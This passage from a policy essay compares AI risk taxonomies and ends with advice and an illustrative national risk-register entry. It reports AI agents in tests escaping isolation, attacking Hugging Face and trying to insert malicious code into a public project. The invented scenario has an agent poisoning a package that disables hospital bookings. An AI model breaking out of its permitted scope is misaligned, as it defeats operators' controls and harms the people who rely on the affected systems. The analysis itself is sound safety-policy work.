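The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' published frameworks with the Code's list. It describes the frameworks as of November 2025, and several companies have revised theirs since.

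| Company | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Under evaluation | Through autonomous AI research | No |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; the rest under research | Yes | Through AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy under research | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Through AI research; misalignment as an exploratory risk | Yes |
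| Meta | Biological and chemical | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Biological and chemical | As a capability with good and bad uses | Yes | No separate category |

The Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Unlike the other frameworks, xAI's sorts risks by cause. Its two main headings are malicious use and loss of control, and it treats hacking as one capability among several.

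Anthropic has more than one list of risks. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and other legal requirements, it named cyber offence, CBRN, and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation. The thresholds in its voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

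In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) asked for legal duties on four risks, but its list differs from the Code's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the fourth risk is AI that automates its own research and development, and manipulation isn't included. The proposal lists biological weapons instead of CBRN. A claim that a developer "covers the four catastrophic risks" is therefore unclear unless it names the list.

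Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combines the two ways of sorting. It puts CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation under misuse, which it defines as harm by threat actors, and covers misalignment and AI research in a separate part. This makes responsibility clearer than in the Code's list. But it assigns each field only one cause, so the vaccine researcher's accident doesn't fit under CBRN.

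### A briefing built on the three classes

Lawyers at Covington used the Report's three risk classes when they summarised the 2026 Report for companies on the firm's blog, Inside Privacy. Their readers are in-house counsel and product teams, who may never train a model but might buy one, sell a product that contains one or employ people who rely on one. The briefing covers deepfake blackmail, bad medical advice, weaker demand for writers and translators, and companion apps. Most of these have no obvious place in the Code's categories.

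The same briefing would be a poor guide to what to worry about most. It follows the Report in listing AI-generated content first and biological weapons fourth, but that order has no meaning. Under malicious use, it repeats the Report's conclusion that AI wasn't yet carrying out cyberattacks fully autonomously. A reader in late 2026 has to correct that with AISI's newer results and with the attack on Hugging Face, which belongs to another class.

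### The case for a short list

Henry Papadatos supports the Code's list in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). He wrote that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four risks when the Code came out. Meta's, for example, left out loss of control. A fixed list stops a company from dropping a risk because it is awkward or expensive to study.

A short list also keeps the work feasible. For each risk, a company has to describe how harm could occur, test the model, estimate the harm's probability and severity, and define tiers in advance. This is already hard to do properly for four risks, as METR's placeholder suggests. Covering all thirteen in the 2025 Report would probably make the work on each less thorough, and for some, such as the global divide in AI research, it isn't clear what a developer would test.

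Outside evaluators also benefit, because they can build a test once and run it on many models. Because GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had both attempted the same simulated network, AISI could say that Astra succeeded where Sol failed.

The argument is weaker when it comes to comparing reports. The Code lets companies define their own tiers and acceptable levels of risk, so two companies could both report an acceptable risk and mean very different things. METR's example for CBRN starts at 100 deaths, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands. Bengio's November 2025 update on risk management found that many frameworks don't explicitly link capabilities to real-world effects.

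Papadatos wants regulators to eventually set explicit limits, and points to American aviation rules, which allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A regulator can set such a limit only for a well-defined event. The four categories narrow the search for those events, but each is still much too broad to count as one.

### The case for defences outside the model

CDT Europe objected that a short list neglects fundamental rights. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different objection, which applies even to the risks on the list. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to arrive over decades because organisations change slowly. Narayanan is also a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report.

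Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong at the later stages where an attack has to succeed, because a model may lack the information to tell whether a request is harmful. For example, a friendly email urging customers to update their account details could be ordinary marketing or the bait for a fraud. The link, the sender and the list of recipients make it harmful, and the model writing the text may have access to none of these. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest businesses, and one that accepted them would help some criminals. An email filter can inspect the link whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

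They also prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from attacks, to keeping powerful AI in a few hands. If protection depends entirely on a few companies guarding their models, one theft or mistake can undo it.

Bengio's update contains evidence for their view. Attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards against malicious instructions about half the time. The best models that anyone can download were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Developers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but in recent research further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning. So even if a company perfectly blocks a capability in its own product, a downloadable model may have that capability without the block a year later.

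Defenders of the short list can answer that outside defences work much better in some fields than in others. Google DeepMind, which weighs this when it recommends how securely to store a model, gives different reasons for each field:

| Field | Reason for stronger security | Reason against the strictest security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Defences against some threats are hard to build | The people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
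| Cyber | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated cyber-defence and social adaptation |
| Harmful manipulation | None stated | Harm develops more slowly, and social defences are viable |

DeepMind recommends the same level for all three, so the table doesn't rank them. But DeepMind's reasoning suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for manipulation, fairly strong for hacking and weakest for biological weapons. Delaying the spread of a dangerous biological capability by a year could help a lot if governments used the year to prepare.

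The defenders' other good example is the attack on Hugging Face. It began inside OpenAI's own test, where OpenAI knew far more than any outsider about what the agents were supposed to do. Nobody had disguised a criminal request as an innocent one.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this too, by favouring familiar engineering controls for autonomous systems, such as monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving a system no more access than it needs. The developer or operator is responsible for these controls, but they sit outside the model and don't depend on it behaving well. OpenAI's isolation of its agents was one such control, and its failure is a reason to build better controls rather than to trust the model's training instead.

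They could add that a test of a model alone can't show how much damage it would do. Nobody was watching the network in AISI's hardest range, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen at a hospital, whether it has good security staff or none. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the 2026 Report also found large gaps in the evidence that outside defences work, although funding for resilience has grown.

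The short list is still the better basis for a developer's legal duties, because some severe risks are hard to stop later and some start with the developer. But it would be a bad list of what a country needs to prepare for. The two sides disagree mostly about where to put additional money and time, and the answer is different for a virus than for a misleading email.

Common lists can also give companies a reason to relax. In its assessment, DeepMind considers whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. If every company reasoned this way, each could justify a release by pointing to the least careful company. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 signatories discussed related "marginal-risk" clauses, which deal with competitors that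 deploy potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office told them to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

### Recording cause and field separately

Readers can use more than one list. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks that researchers collected from existing classifications, labels each risk by cause and by domain. The causal labels show whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. Each causal label has a third option for risks that fit neither of the other two or are described without that detail. The domain label is one of seven, such as misinformation or privacy and security.

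The first version of the database, in August 2024, listed 777 risks from 43 documents. By April 2025 it listed more than 1,600 from 65. These are counts of risks people have written about, so a large number in one domain may only mean that it is a popular subject.

With separate labels, a user can search for every unintended harm, every harm to privacy, or every unintended harm to privacy. The Report and the Code could be combined the same way, with one column for the three classes and another for the four categories plus "none", giving 15 combinations. The agents' attack on Hugging Face and the spies' campaign would have different labels in the first column and share at least one in the second.

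One drawback of the extra columns is that they divide the risks into many groups. Three causal questions with three answers each make 27 combinations, or 189 with the seven domains. If 1,600 risks were spread evenly, each combination would have about eight. In practice, some would be crowded and many nearly empty, so comparisons between them could easily be misleading.

Each added label also gives coders another chance to disagree. If two coders agree on any one label 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they would agree on both of two labels 81% of the time and on all of four labels only 66% of the time. The separation is also never perfect. One of the repository's seven domains, "malicious actors and misuse", is itself partly a cause.

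### Advice for three users

A compliance team at a company that has signed the Code should start with the four categories. The European Commission says its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code, so even a well-argued assessment of "malfunctions" would leave the team exposed. The team should then go through the Code's open-ended route and add a line on intent to every scenario, so that someone has to consider what the model might do by itself as well as what a criminal might do with it. METR marks the legal source of each provision, a practice worth copying for any company that also has to follow SB 53. The team can use the crosswalk to draw evidence from the Report.

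A government that keeps a national risk register should use the three classes as its checklist. Unlike developers, it has powers over schools, hospitals, unemployment benefits and the police, so it needs a list that includes job losses and dependence on a single supplier. Starting from the 2025 edition is safer because the later one dropped several subjects. But the classes are too broad to be register entries. Nobody can assign a likelihood to "malfunctions" or prepare for it. The government should write a specific scenario for each entry, estimate its severity and likelihood separately, and record the Code's category beside it so that officials can find the relevant company reports.

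An incident database should record cause and field in separate columns, despite the extra work. Some researchers will want to count misuse, some regulators will want every cyber incident, and the database's staff can't predict who will ask for what. Staff should record the basic facts of each incident before labeling it, so that if the Code changes in 2027, they can relabel old incidents without investigating them again. The cause column needs an "unknown" option, and coders should be able to choose several categories, or none.

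### One register entry

The following entry is for a national risk register. Its scenario and severity numbers are invented, but its evidence comes from the AISI cases in earlier sections.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An AI agent under test disables hospital booking systems |
| Scenario | A developer tells an agent to stay inside a test network. The agent gets out and puts malicious code into a public software package. Hospitals install the update automatically and their booking systems stop. |
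| Intent | The developer wanted a contained test, and nobody wanted an attack |
| What failed | The agent's behaviour, the isolation of the test, and the review of the package |
| Class in the Report | Malfunctions, under reliability issues |
| Category in the Code | Loss of control; also cyber offence, if "enabling" includes an attack by the model itself |
| Match type | Reliability issues overlaps with both categories, but the overlap with cyber offence is uncertain |
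| Severity | 40 hospitals without bookings for three days. At 1,000 appointments each per day, that disrupts 120,000 appointments. Delays could cost lives. |
| Likelihood | Possible within five years; low confidence |
| Evidence for | An agent in AISI's tests tried to get malicious code into a real public project. GPT-6 Astra completed similar attacks in simulation. |
| Evidence against | A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no real harm |
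| Measurable before release | How often the agent leaves its permitted scope, but not how quickly hospitals would recover |
| Action by the developer | Isolate tests, watch them continuously, and stop them at the first sign of outside activity |
| Action by others | Maintainers check changes from unknown contributors. Hospitals delay automatic updates and keep an offline copy of each week's appointments. |
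| Lead department | Health, with the national cyber security agency |
| Legal gap | The Code may not apply if the developer never releases the model |
| Review | Every year, and after any similar incident |

The likelihood is the weakest part. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, but that is a rate per run in an artificial setting with the filters off. Estimating an annual probability would also require the number of such tests that developers run each year, the share with a route to the internet, and the chance that hospitals install the altered package before someone notices. Developers know some of this and could tell the government in confidence.

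The legal gap exists because, as AI Frontiers points out, the AI Act regulates models on the EU market but not those a company uses only for its own research. The government could still ask developers to report on internal models, as METR does in its November template.

If a criminal gang had told the agent to attack the hospitals, the class would change to malicious use, and the remedies would also include police work and customer checks. The severity and the advice to keep an offline copy of the appointments would stay the same.
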